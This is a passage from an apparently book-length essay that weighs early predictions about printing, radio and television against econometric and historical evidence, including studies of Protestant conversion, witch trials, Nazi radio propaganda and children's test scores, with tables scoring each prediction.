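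Dittmar's simplest comparison controls for a city's size, universities, political status and access to rivers and the sea. In it, cities with an early press grew 0.19 log points more between 1500 and 1600 than similar cities without one, ending the century about 21 percent larger than they otherwise would have been. The same cities had no significant growth advantage between 1400 and 1500, before printing could have made much difference.

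However, printers might have chosen towns that were about to boom. To deal with this, Dittmar used a city's distance from Mainz as an *instrument*, something that changes who gets a technology but has no other effect on the outcome. Nearly all the early printers were Germans who had learned the trade from Gutenberg's circle, and the recipe for the metal, a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, stayed secret for decades. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get an early press for reasons unrelated to their prospects. When Dittmar used only the differences in adoption that distance predicts, the estimated gain rose to 0.58 log points, or about 78 percent.

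The estimates are less reliable than they look. Without adjustment, the growth advantage of the early printing cities was 20 percentage points by 1600 but only 7 by 1800. The effect was also concentrated in ports. In one version of the analysis, it was very large for port cities, only 16 of which had early presses, and statistically indistinguishable from zero elsewhere. That fits the account of merchants learning arithmetic, but it means most of the result depends on a small number of cities.

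The growth of printing cities also doesn't show that Europe as a whole became richer. More people died than were born in cities of this period, so cities grew by attracting migrants, and some of the printing cities' gains may have been losses elsewhere. Dittmar assumes they weren't and offers some evidence. But economists who have looked for an effect on productivity across whole economies, such as Gregory Clark, have found none, perhaps because books were such a small part of what people bought.

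The most serious objection is to using distance from Mainz as the instrument. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, points out that more than 120 cities already had presses by 1480, so distance from Mainz is unlikely to have determined which cities had one by 1500. She also uses a simulated country to show how easily distance can mislead. She made an outcome depend entirely on distance from one point, then tested whether it was related to distance from another point chosen at random. She found a statistically significant relationship 94 percent of the time, because places near each other tend to be similar.

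Dittmar had partly anticipated this. He repeated his calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg in place of distance from Mainz, and only Mainz gave a significant result. But the estimates for the other cities, which ranged from −14.25 to 2.21, were too imprecise to rule out an effect. There is reasonably good evidence that presses helped trading cities grow, but much weaker evidence of how much.

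### Protestant cities

Jared Rubin used the same instrument to test whether cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. Every version of his paper found that they were, but the estimated effect varied considerably. *Printing and Protestants*, a January 2011 working paper (Rubin 2011), estimated an effect of 19 percentage points by 1560 within the Holy Roman Empire, compared with 8.8 points without the instrument. Rubin's June 2011 draft compared cities within ten miles of a press with those farther away and reported 57.4 points by 1600. His May 2012 draft reported 52.1 points for cities with a press of their own. The published article, Rubin (2014), reported at least 29 points by 1600.

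The versions use different dates and definitions, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the published figure for 1600 is larger than the January 2011 draft's figure for 1560, even though that draft reported that the effect weakened over time. The safest reading is that early printing cities were more likely to turn Protestant, by a margin that depends heavily on the method.

Other researchers doubt that presses were the deciding factor. Davide Cantoni, in *Adopting a New Religion*, argues that local rulers decided whether their territories became Protestant. The emperor might punish a prince who left the Catholic Church, so converting was safer when a strong neighbor had already done so. A study of more than 190 towns, described in Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), found that competition among printers mattered. Cities with more printing firms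 before the Reformation later produced more Protestant works, even allowing for how much they had printed before.

A comparison between cities also misses any effect that reaches all of them, as it would with automatic telephone switching. By Zhao's figures, printers in five cities had issued Luther's work within about two months of the Ninety-Five Theses of October 1517, and presses produced some ten million copies of pamphlets by all authors between 1518 and 1530. People in towns with no press could get pamphlets from a peddler or hear someone read them aloud. Printing may therefore have affected the Reformation as a whole more than it affected which cities joined it.

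### Witch trials

Printing also spread a book that none of the people quoted above worried about. In 1487 the Dominican inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published *Malleus maleficarum*, a manual that told judges why witches threatened Christian society and how to question and convict them. The idea of a conspiracy of witches was older than the press, but it had mostly stayed among theologians. Printers issued 28 editions of the *Malleus* by 1650. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

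Sociologists have tested the connection on 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire between 1400 and 1650, about a quarter of which held a witch trial. After allowing for religious battles, harvest weather, type of government and the city's place in the trade network, they found that the odds of a city's first trial were about 30 percent higher when printers had issued about 2.8 editions of the *Malleus* in the previous ten years than when they had issued the average 1.1. The odds in any single year were small to begin with.

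This is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. The number of recent editions in a given year is the same for every city, so the result depends only on timing, and anything else that rose and fell with the reprints across the region could have produced it. Cities nearer to where the book was printed were no more likely to hold trials, which counts against the claim that reading it was what mattered. A city's trading connections to other well-connected cities were a much stronger predictor of trials.

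Printers may also have reissued the manual because people already wanted witch trials. The researchers respond that only five of the nine cities that printed it held any trials, and three of those held none after 1489. That makes local demand an unlikely explanation, but printers could still have been selling to buyers elsewhere. The manual seems likely to have helped trials spread, but the study can't show how many people would have lived without it.

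The censors would probably not have stopped the book. In 1479 the pope had authorized the University of Cologne to police printing, and early editions of the book carried an endorsement from its theologians.

### Whose values, and which century

In 1500, a bishop could reasonably have thought that the Church was right to welcome printing. It was one of the printers' biggest early customers, ordering service books, indulgences and appeals for war against the Turks. Uniform worship was harder to achieve. According to Simon Ditchfield's review, Uwe Michael Lang's *The Roman Mass from Early Christian Origins to Tridentine Reform* (2022) argues that print at first made service books more varied, because bishops couldn't control local printers. Gillion (2021) found that printers in Salzburg struggled with the red notes that the missal's music required, and some copies ended up with notes that others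 lacked. Nowakowska doubts that parishes simply did as they were told.

Fifty years later, the same bishop would have had to take into account the Reformation, in which Protestants used the press to break up the Church he had hoped it would unite. By 1570, Pope Pius V had made Catholic worship more uniform by issuing a printed breviary and missal for the whole Church, though he allowed local customs at least two hundred years old to continue.

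A Lutheran would have counted the Reformation as printing's greatest benefit. Someone with no stake in either church would weigh cheaper books and busier ports against religious war and executions, and their answer would still depend on when they made the judgment. Dittmar suggests that the wars between Catholics and Protestants may have offset some of the economic gains from printing, and he argues that the wars can't be treated as unrelated to printing because print helped spread the ideas behind them. In Germany, cities with early presses grew more slowly than other cities between 1500 and 1800, partly because of the Thirty Years War.

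The sheet marks every verdict on whether printing did more good than harm as undecided, because the answer for the period these predictions were about depends on the date and on whose values count. Most people today would probably say that printing did far more good than harm, and so that Bussi was right and Filippo wrong. But they are judging more than five centuries, and their schooling and science developed alongside the printed book.

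### Six verdicts

The sheet covers three favorable verdicts, two hostile ones and Berthold's, which was mixed. The cutoff for judging most of the predictions is 1600. The cutoff for the bishops' promise of uniform worship is about 1520, because the bishops expected to enforce uniformity themselves.

Because the poorest people mostly couldn't read, Bussi's claim is better restated as a prediction that people of modest means would be able to afford books. That prediction was right. Dittmar estimates that book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, and the cause was the one Bussi gave.

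Perotti was also right to fear that faulty texts would spread. The first printed edition of Ovid, produced in Bologna and full of errors, drove a much better one from Rome off the market. But scholars gained a great deal from printed texts that they could compare and correct, and Perotti condemned particular books, not printing itself.

Filippo was wrong that the presses would impoverish the city. By 1500 Venice was producing about one in seven of Europe's books, and Dittmar found that cities with early presses grew faster on average over the next century, though not in every country. Nobody has measured whether printed copies of Ovid corrupted young readers, and it is unclear how many scribes lost their living, since customers were still ordering manuscripts decades later.

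Both Filippo and Berthold foresaw that people would leave orthodox belief once scripture circulated in their own language. Many did, but the two men expected this to happen because untrained readers would interpret the Bible for themselves. Rubin's account of the Reformation credits reforming preachers and, perhaps even more, printed pamphlets, which people often heard read aloud because most could not read. These explanations differ somewhat, so the reason is marked undecided on the sheet. Berthold's approval of printing depended on censorship, which failed.

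Luther was partly describing what he had already seen. The presses did carry his teaching across Germany, but the last days did not arrive.

| Verdict | Predicted change | Did it come? | For the stated reason? | Judgment on balance right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bussi, 1468 (favorable) | Books within reach of people of modest means | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| Perotti, 1470 (hostile) | Faulty texts spread and stay in use | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
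| Filippo de Strata, 1473–74 and later (hostile) | Cities with presses grow poorer | No | No | Undecided |
| | Scribes lose their living | Undecided | Undecided | Same verdict, counted once |
| | Cheap books corrupt the young | Undecided | Undecided | Same verdict, counted once |
| | Ordinary people leave orthodox belief | Yes | Undecided | Same verdict, counted once |
| Bishops' prefaces, 1478–1500 (favorable) | Uniform worship within each diocese | No | No | Undecided |
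| Berthold of Henneberg, 1485 (mixed) | Unlearned readers of German scripture leave the Church's teaching | Yes | Undecided | Undecided |
| Luther and his followers, 16th century (favorable) | Reformation teaching spreads widely | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| | The Antichrist falls and the last days come | No | No | Same verdict, counted once |

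## Radio

The Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi sent Morse code more than a kilometer through the air in 1895, and for the next twenty-five years people mostly used radio as a wireless telegraph to reach one particular receiver, often a ship at sea. Broadcasting to anyone with a set took off after November 1920, when station KDKA in Pittsburgh reported the results of the American presidential election. Governments and companies then ran broadcasting very differently from country to country, and in Germany control passed from one side of a political struggle to the other almost overnight. Radio is therefore the best of the six cases for studying how much a technology's effects depend on who runs it.

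### Peace, education and a common language

Marconi made the most famous prediction. Narodny (1912), in *Marconi's Plans for the World*, quotes him as saying that the wireless era would "make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous". He was thinking of wireless power rather than better communication. Within two generations, he expected state-owned stations at places like Niagara Falls to send out power, heat and light by radio waves, and even to fertilize fields. He thought governments that owned all the power would eventually own the railways, ships and factories as well. He didn't explain why war would then look ridiculous.

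None of this happened, and Marconi's career counts against the prediction. According to *Making Radio into a Tool for War* (Cawte, 1996), his first customer was the British War Office, which sent five of his sets to the Boer War. He joined the Fascist movement in 1923, and after Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, he twice defended the invasion in broadcasts to the United States.

John Carty, the AT&T engineer who had hoped that the telephone would unite the world's peoples, later made the same prediction about radio. In a Washington speech in February 1920, he said that easy wireless conversation between continents was only a few years away. He thought it would end war by removing suspicion between nations and would lead to a common language, according to the Washington Herald's *Wireless Talk Over World Will Bring Universal Peace, Telephone Expert Predicts* (1920). Merlin Aylesworth, head of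 the American network NBC, also thought that radio might produce an international language, according to Time.

In practice, broadcasters used their listeners' languages. By the mid-1930s a shortwave station in Rome was transmitting in nineteen languages, and in 1937 NBC began a service in six. Much of the foreign broadcasting was propaganda. When Prague raised the power of its transmitter to drown out Hungarian programs, Hungary raised its own. By Cawte's figures, the total transmitter power in use in Europe grew from 116 kilowatts in 1926 to 8,000 in 1938.

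A common language was a more realistic hope within the United States, where many families still spoke an immigrant language at home or in church. Hilmes (2012), in *Radio and the Imagined Community*, argues that network announcers made unaccented English a way into the middle class for the descendants of immigrants. But a breezy, slangy style soon became dominant on the air, and many listeners objected to the announcers' stilted speech. Schools were also teaching standard English, so it is hard to know how much of the change radio caused.

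In 1924 the science writer Waldemar Kaempffert imagined "a super radio university educating the world" and thought any home could become an extension of Harvard or Carnegie Hall. He also thought radio was making Americans feel, think and live together, according to extracts in America in Class' *The Radio as New Technology* (2013). That December, Hans Bredow, the German broadcasting commissioner, told American listeners that radio could turn the world into a single auditorium and bring education to isolated people, according to German History in Documents and Images.

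Kaempffert noted in the same article that AT&T expected advertising to pay for broadcasting. It did, and this worked against the radio university he had imagined. Sponsors wanted large audiences, so entertainment filled much more of the schedule than education did, according to Elon University's history of radio. Some universities offered courses on the air, and many people heard their first symphony on the radio, but American radio in 1940 was not mainly educational.

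James Harbord, Sarnoff's predecessor as president of RCA, made a more careful argument that radio would help democracy in an April 1929 article, excerpted in America in Class' *The Radio*. He argued that a speaker at a rally could whip up a crowd with gestures and flashing eyes, but a radio listener sat alone at home, "free from the contagion of the crowd", where only logic could move him. He had some recent evidence from the 1928 campaign, when the two presidential candidates addressed a radio audience of thirty to forty million people by one estimate, and The New York Times noticed that the old style of oratory was failing. But Harbord had a financial interest in promoting radio, since RCA sold sets. He also assumed, without offering evidence, that a voice without a crowd could not stir strong feelings.

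### Silence, jazz and crime dramas

Harbord was replying to Jack Woodford, a pulp fiction writer who had attacked radio in the same magazine a month earlier. Woodford said that people had expected radio to bring a new culture but had received another way for advertisers to pester them. He complained that hosts now sat their guests around the set instead of talking to them, and that there was little danger that Americans would "resort to the vice of thinking". He expected radio to disappear, which the novelist H. G. Wells also predicted in the 1920s.

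They were wrong about that. The share of American households with a radio grew from a little over 40 percent in 1930 to 83 percent in 1940, according to American RadioWorks' *Radio: The Internet of the 1930s*, even though the Depression had left many families short of money. Woodford's complaint about thought and conversation is harder to test. The journalist Anne O'Hare McCormick made a similar complaint in 1932, writing of radio's "almost anesthetic effect upon the mind". American RadioWorks concludes that radio produced neither a nation of drones nor a new age of engaged citizens. That seems right, but radio could still have reduced conversation somewhat without anyone recording it.

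People also disagreed about what radio would do to local culture. In the early 1920s, when most stations were local and independent, some parents feared that radio would bring in too much variety. Hilmes quotes a 1924 article about a typical family in which the ten-year-old daughter hunts for jazz stations, though her mother "abominates jazz". Cities kept races and classes apart, and the girl's parents would never have let her go to a jazz club. But the mother was delighted that the older children now spent about five times as many evenings at home.

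The national networks, beginning with NBC in 1926, reassured parents like her but created the opposite problem, a single approved culture. Even upper-class Southern accents soon became unacceptable on network programs. Whether this was a loss depends partly on taste, and tastes have changed. Most people today would count the spread of jazz as one of radio's benefits.

In the 1930s the argument moved to children's programs, especially crime and adventure serials. A group of mothers in Scarsdale, New York, complained that the programs "shatter nerves, stimulate emotions of horror, and teach bad grammar", according to Time's *Mothers v. Curdlers*. The mothers polled their children, who voted for the thrillers.

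*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a 1941 study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 by the American pediatrician Mary Preston. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, which they took in "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". She reported that children who heard or saw more of these dramas were more nervous and fearful, slept and ate worse, and had poorer general health.

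The study can't show that radio caused any of this. Preston compared heavy users with light users, and a nervous child may be more drawn to thrillers or more likely to stay in for the evening. The families also differed. Preston remarked that spoiled children listened until around ten at night and less indulged ones until around nine, according to an excerpt from a book by Jason Feifer in Future. Children whose parents set few limits might sleep badly with or without a radio. Preston also counted films and radio together, so her results can't isolate the effect of either. If more than half of all children meet a definition of addiction, the definition may include ordinary enthusiasm.

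John DeBoer, a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, took more direct measurements. He questioned 738 schoolchildren, had observers watch 486 of them listen, and attached 148 to a modified lie detector that recorded breathing, pulse and blood pressure. Time's *Measured Thrills* reported that the children often had violent physical reactions. These reactions show that the programs excited the children, as intended, but not that the programs did lasting harm.

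Most experts who wrote about thrillers at the time thought they were harmless for most children, and perhaps even good for them. But Dennis (1998), in *Chills and thrills*, found that these experts relied on psychoanalytic theories about releasing emotion, with very little research to support them. The psychology paper *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* points out that worry about thrillers has since faded. People may stop worrying about a familiar thing whether or not it did harm, though, so this is weak evidence that Preston was wrong.

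### Verdicts that depended on control

Some people thought radio could do either good or harm, depending on who controlled it and how they used it. In 1924 Karl Jarres, the German interior minister, warned that uncontrolled political broadcasting could improperly influence the masses. The German state then took a majority stake in the company that produced the political news, and in 1926 it banned political content altogether, according to *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015).

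The playwright Bertolt Brecht objected in 1932 that radio only distributed programs to a silent public, and argued that it could be a superb means of communication if listeners could also speak. He was proposing what radio should become, so there is no prediction to score. Hilda Matheson, who had run the BBC's talks department, came closer to a forecast in 1933. She hoped that radio would strengthen people's ability to think for themselves, and said that otherwise it would become "a huge agency of standardization", according to American Heritage.

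Countries made different choices about radio. Lenin asked the Soviet leadership to back it because it would be useful for war and propaganda. Britain turned its private broadcasting company into a public corporation in 1927. American regulators favored large commercial stations, although the American Civil Liberties Union asked them to prefer nonprofit ones for the sake of diverse opinion. It is hard to learn much by comparing these countries directly, because they differed in so many other ways. Germany is more informative because control of radio changed there while the transmitters and most of the listeners stayed the same.

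### Germany, 1928 to 1942

Adena and colleagues divide German radio before the Second World War into three periods. Until 1929 it carried concerts, lectures and weather reports, with almost no politics. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties forced a referendum against paying war reparations, and the government began to use radio to defend itself. Over the next three years it put its own speakers on the air and almost entirely excluded the Nazis, who appeared only four times before Hitler took office. The third period began on January 30, 1933, when Hitler became chancellor. In the five-week campaign before the March election he spoke on the radio sixteen times. The government had put the regional stations under the Interior Ministry in 1932, so he inherited a centralized system.

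To measure radio's effect, the researchers first calculated signal strength in each of roughly 950 districts from the position, frequency and power of every transmitter and the terrain in between. They then used the relation between signal strength and paid radio subscriptions to predict the share of households in each district that had a radio. Finally, they compared how the Nazi vote changed from one election to the next in districts with good and poor reception.

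Transmitters stood near big cities, where people voted differently regardless of radio. The comparison therefore adjusts for population, distance to the nearest large town, occupations, unemployment, region and how each district voted in 1924, before radio was available to the general public.

The Nazis won 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928 and about 18.2 percent in September 1930. Their gain was 0.217 points smaller for each extra percentage point of households with a predicted radio subscription. The average district had a predicted share of 18.76 percent, which implies that radio reduced the gain by about 4.1 points (0.217 × 18.76). Without radio, by this estimate, the Nazis would have won about 22.3 percent, close to the 24.5 percent won by the Social Democrats, the largest party.

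In March 1933 the relation was reversed. Each extra percentage point of predicted radio subscriptions added 0.128 points to the Nazi gain since the previous November. At the average subscription share of 22.83 percent, that comes to 2.9 points, about a quarter of the whole gain. Without those points, the Nazis would have won 41.0 percent of the vote instead of 43.9. They would still have been by far the largest party, but they and their Nationalist allies together won only about 52 percent, and they would have lost that majority if those voters had gone to the opposition.

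The reversal is more convincing than either figure alone. When the researchers repeated the calculation using signal strength from a single date for both elections, the effect still changed from negative in 1930 to positive in 1933. Reception also had no effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was apolitical. If places with good reception had simply been places that disliked the Nazis, good reception should have predicted a lower Nazi vote in all three elections.

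The sizes of these effects are less certain. Even the district with the fewest subscribers in 1931 had about 4.5 for every hundred households, so any estimate for a Germany with no radio extrapolates beyond the data. The estimated effects were also larger when the researchers used actual subscriptions instead of predicted ones. They calculate that 58 percent of the people who joined the Nazi party early in 1933 did so because of radio. That is hard to reconcile with radio's modest effect on votes, though radio may affect a membership drive differently.

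Nazi radio seems to have been less persuasive at first than the government broadcasts that came before it. Assuming four voters for every subscription, the researchers estimate that government broadcasts in 1930 persuaded about 37 percent of the listeners they could have won over, while the Nazi campaign of 1933 persuaded about 10 percent. The Nazi campaign was short and aimed at poor workers, who seldom owned a set, and it is easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it.

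For the later 1930s, when there were no free elections, the researchers measured how ordinary Germans treated Jews by counting antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938, and deportations before 1942, which often followed denunciations by neighbors. A city with a radio signal one standard deviation stronger had 22 percent more letters and 21 percent more deportations. Radio had no clear effect on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, probably because the Nazi Party organized them itself.

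Radio's effect differed greatly between cities. It was roughly three times the average in cities that had massacred their Jewish residents during the Black Death in the fourteenth century, where earlier research had shown that antisemitism remained stronger. In cities that had had a Jewish community but no massacre, a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 28 percent fewer deportations and 45 percent fewer letters. Broadcasts that only told people they could attack Jews without punishment should not have reduced hostility anywhere. More likely, listeners who knew the claims were false came to distrust the government. This evidence is weaker than the election results because it compares different cities at one time, not the same cities before and after a change in control of radio.

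Germany's experience counts against Harbord's theory. Millions of Germans listened to Hitler at home, away from the crowd, and some changed their votes. Jarres was right that political broadcasting could sway the masses, but he feared broadcasters outside the government's control. The worst abuse came from the government, through stations that earlier ministers had centralized.

### Rwanda, America and Burkina Faso

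Studies of other countries also find both good and harmful effects. David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, studied RTLM, a station that urged Rwandans to kill the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby, so he compared how many people the courts later prosecuted in each. He attributed about 10 percent of the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the broadcasts. Much of the effect came through militias that spread from villages with reception to neighboring villages.

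In the United States, where the government didn't run the stations, a demagogue could still buy time on them. Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest with tens of millions of listeners, supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 but later turned against him. In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, Tianyi Wang (2021) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to Coughlin's broadcasts cut Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about two percentage points, though Roosevelt still won easily. Places with more exposure were also more likely to form a branch of a pro-Nazi organization, and they bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War.

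David Strömberg (2004), in *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, found a more hopeful effect in the same decade. Counties received about 0.6 percent more federal relief money per person for each extra percentage point of households with a radio. He argues that governors rewarded voters who could hear what their politicians were doing. That supports the 1920s hope that radio would help citizens hold politicians to account, but some of the money may have come at the expense of counties with fewer radios.

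In *The Media or the Message?* (2021), Rachel Glennerster, Joanna Murray and Victor Pouliquen report a randomized trial in Burkina Faso that separated the effect of having a radio from the effect of what was broadcast. Eight of sixteen local stations, chosen at random, ran a family planning campaign for two and a half years, and about 1,500 women were given radios. Use of modern contraception rose by about six percentage points in the campaign areas. Receiving a radio made women more likely to use contraception in those areas, but about five points less likely elsewhere.

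None of these studies measures radio's net social effect. Each covers only one or a few outcomes in one country, and there is no common unit for votes, killings and contraceptive use. They also compare places or people within that country, so, like the comparisons between printing cities, they miss any effect radio had on the whole country at once. None of them counts entertainment, which may be radio's largest benefit. According to American RadioWorks, surveys found that American listeners in the 1930s spent more than four hours a day with the radio, mostly on music, comedy and drama that were free once they had bought a set.

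### Eight verdicts

The sheet covers four favorable judgments, two unfavorable ones and two conditional ones. The cutoff for assessing them is 1950, except for Preston's, which needs another decade or so for the children to grow up. Marconi's prediction of peace depended on wireless power, which never came. He had predicted wireless power too, so the failure counts against him.

Kaempffert, Harbord and Woodford wrote mainly about the United States, so their predictions are judged here by radio's effects in that country. Radio seems to have done more good than harm there, for much the same reason as the farm telephone. Families bought sets in hard times and kept listening, while the harms that researchers have measured, such as Coughlin's influence, look small by comparison. Someone who put a very high value on conversation and serious culture might still agree with Woodford.

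Marconi and Carty spoke about radio's effect on the whole world. Judging that effect means weighing the pleasure and information that radio gave hundreds of millions of people against its part in Nazi persecution and in propaganda before and during the Second World War. The answer could depend on which country is considered, so it is undecided. Jarres, Matheson and Preston did not say whether radio would do more good than harm.

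| Verdict | Predicted change | Did it come? | For the stated reason? | Judgment on balance right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marconi, 1912 (favorable) | War becomes impossible | No | No | Undecided |
| Carty, 1920 (favorable) | Wireless conversation ends war | No | No | Undecided |
| | The world adopts a common tongue | No | No | Same verdict, counted once |
| Jarres, 1924 (conditional) | Political broadcasts sway the masses | Yes | No | Undecided |
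| Kaempffert, 1924 (favorable) | Radio becomes a university for the public | No | No | Yes |
| | Americans feel and think more alike | Undecided | Undecided | Same verdict, counted once |
| Woodford, 1929 (hostile) | Thinking and conversation decline | Undecided | Undecided | No |
| | Radio passes into oblivion | No | No | Same verdict, counted once |
| Harbord, 1929 (favorable) | Logic replaces mob feeling in politics | No | No | Yes |
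| | Radio helps to bring enduring peace | No | No | Same verdict, counted once |
| Matheson, 1933 (conditional) | Radio standardizes people unless it teaches them to think | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Preston, 1941 (hostile) | Crime dramas do lasting harm to children | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

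## Television

American television grew out of radio, with the same networks, the same funding from sponsors and the same licensing agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Children soon spent a great deal of time watching television. Schramm, Lyle and Parker (1961), in *Television in the Lives of Our Children*, reported that sixth and seventh graders watched three to four hours a day.

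### Hopes and warnings

In the 1939 article in which Sarnoff hoped television would help Americans reach the highest cultural level in history, he also made several more modest predictions. He thought television might become families' main source of entertainment, education and news, and would let the best teachers lecture to millions of children at once. He expected sponsors to talk less, because they could show a product instead of describing it. He also thought candidates for office would need showmanship more than a good radio voice, and that their looks might matter more. In 1945 he added that international television could help preserve peace, since "pictures are an international language".

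E. B. White declined to say whether television would save the world or ruin it, but he predicted how people would spend their time. In a passage reprinted in The Frailest Thing's *E.B. White, Prophetic Media Critic*, he expected people to spend more of each day on sounds and images that were "distant and concocted", and to neglect what was near them. Eventually, he thought, a face on the screen might seem more real than a face across the room. Teachout dates the essay to July 1938 and Harper's own archive lists it under October, both before regular American broadcasts began.

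Predictions about television in the postwar years were mixed. A retrospective in American Heritage describes the period as a time when every right-thinking American expected bad news about television. It quotes the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who predicted in 1949 that "much of what is still wholesome in our lives will perish". His prediction is too vague to score because he didn't say what would perish. Around 1950, Time reported, the New York station WOR-TV sealed the predictions of the city's television critics in a box to be opened a century later, and most of them were optimistic. But Harriet Van Horne of the World-Telegram and Sun wrote that Americans were "becoming less literate by the minute", and that television would absorb the time they had spent reading books and thinking.

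Daniel Marsh's remark about a nation of morons applied only if programs stayed as they were. The journalist Edward R. Murrow's warning in October 1958 was also conditional. He told news directors that future historians would find evidence of "decadence, escapism, and insulation from the realities of the world" in the networks' schedules. Murrow said television could teach and even inspire, but only if people were determined to use it that way. Otherwise, it was "merely wires and lights in a box", a line quoted in Laboratorium's *He Wasn’t Just Talking About Television* (2005).

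In May 1961 Newton Minow, the new chairman of the FCC, challenged broadcasters to watch television for a whole day and assured them that they would see "a vast wasteland". He had watched for a whole day himself one Saturday, according to Baughman's *Minow's viewers*. Minow later complained that people had misread the speech, saying in an interview quoted in Television Academy's *50 Years Later* (2011) that it didn't condemn all of television. He had in fact told the broadcasters that nothing was better than television when it was good. He was describing the programs of 1961 and pressing the stations he regulated to improve them, not making a forecast. But if, eleven years after Marsh's prediction, programs were still as bad as Minow said, then Marsh's condition had held and his prediction got a fair test.

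Neil Postman restated the critics' case in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), too late to count as an early judgment. Unlike Murrow and Minow, he didn't think better programs would help. He thought trivial shows did little harm because nobody took them seriously. He worried more about news, politics and religion on television, because he thought the medium turned every subject into entertainment.

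### Two studies of children

In 1954, when about three million of Britain's fifteen million homes had a television, the BBC's audience researchers suggested that the Nuffield Foundation sponsor an independent study of television and children. At the time, some people thought television was bad on balance, because it tired children, hurt their schoolwork and made them passive. Others thought it widened children's interests, encouraged hobbies and helped them at school.

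Himmelweit, Oppenheim and Vince (1958), in *Television and the Child*, tested these claims while many children still had no television. They questioned 4,500 children in London, Portsmouth, Sunderland and Bristol, and matched each viewer with a child of the same sex, age, intelligence and social class who had no set at home, which left 1,854 children. Families who bought sets early might still have differed from the rest, so the researchers also questioned 2,200 children in Norwich just as a new transmitter was opening, when almost no family there had a set. A year later, they compared the children whose families had got one with those whose families hadn't.

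The Norwich visit prevented at least one easy mistake, which was to blame television because viewers in the four cities went to Sunday school less often than their matched partners. In Norwich, children whose families were about to buy a set already went less often.

The evidence did not support most of the fears. Viewers reported no more morning tiredness than other children, and teachers rated their concentration no lower, although half the teachers in a separate survey listed tiredness and poor concentration among television's three main effects. Himmelweit and colleagues found no evidence of "passivity" in any of the five senses they distinguished. Most viewers kept up at school, although the brightest fell slightly behind. Book reading dropped when a family got a television but recovered within a few years.

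The hopeful predictions were not much more accurate. Few children took up a hobby or visited a museum because of something they had seen on television. Younger and less able children did gain general knowledge, about as much as a child normally gains in four or five months, and some children became interested in a wider range of books. Television also had a small but consistent effect on how children thought about jobs and success, an effect few people had been arguing about.

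Schramm and colleagues gathered information from nearly 6,000 children and 2,000 parents in ten North American communities. They concluded that for most children, under most conditions, most television was probably "neither particularly harmful nor particularly beneficial". They thought the effect depended on the child's intelligence, friendships and home life. Children who had television started school with vocabularies about a grade ahead, but older children learned little from it that they would not have learned anyway. The study's main sponsor supported educational television, and the researchers' sharpest criticism was that commercial television taught so little.

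They also compared two similar Canadian towns, only one of which had television. First graders in the town with television watched for about 100 minutes a day. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2007) reports that these children spent 35 fewer minutes on radio, 33 fewer at play, 20 fewer on reading and films, and 13 fewer asleep than first graders in the other town. Together, these reductions account for all the time spent watching television. The comparison rests on one pair of towns, but it shows how much of television's effect on children came through *displacement*, one activity crowding out another.

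Neither team settled whether violence on television led to real violence. The columnist Walter Lippmann had written that there could be no real doubt that rising sadistic crime was closely linked to the violence in films, television and comic books. Schramm and colleagues thought that television could increase aggression in a child who already had serious troubles at home or with friends, but was at most a contributing cause of delinquency. According to History Matters, the psychologist Eleanor Maccoby and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld both stressed how little the research could prove when they testified to the Senate in 1955.

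### Test scores

Gentzkow and Shapiro came much closer to testing Marsh's prediction about intelligence. They used the test scores of more than 300,000 American students in grades 6, 9 and 12 in 1965. Television had reached the students' cities at different times, partly by accident. The FCC stopped issuing licenses in September 1948 because stations were interfering with one another, and didn't start again until April 1952.

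In a city that got its first television station in 1954, sixth graders in 1965 had lived with television for nearly all their lives, while twelfth graders had been about six when it arrived. In a city with a station by 1948, both classes had grown up with it. If early viewing harmed children, sixth graders should have done worse relative to twelfth graders in the late city than in the early one. Comparing classes within a city removes any lasting difference between cities, such as better schools. Larger and richer cities tended to get stations sooner, so Gentzkow and Shapiro also adjusted for population and income.

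"Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores" (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) estimated that each extra year of television before school age raised test scores in adolescence by about 0.02 standard deviations, and ruled out a drop of more than about 0.03. If the effect is the same each year, five years of preschool television would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 54th, or at worst to about the 44th. The gains in verbal, reading and general knowledge scores were largest for children who spoke another language at home, children whose mothers hadn't finished high school, and children who weren't white.

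The evidence from Norway is less favorable. Until 1981 the state broadcaster had a monopoly and a duty to contribute to public education, according to The Times' *Trash TV makes boys ‘less intelligent’, researchers claim* (2019). Cable television then brought commercial channels to different municipalities at different times. Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2019), in *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, found that boys with more exposure to these channels had lower IQ scores and were less likely to finish high school. Ten years of exposure lowered their scores by about 1.8 points. The scores came from the army's tests of conscripts, who were all men, but the researchers also looked at high school completion among women and found no effect.

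These results conflict less than they seem to. A standard deviation in IQ is 15 points, so 1.8 points over ten years is about 0.012 standard deviations a year. Gentzkow and Shapiro couldn't rule out harm of that size, though the two teams measured exposure differently.

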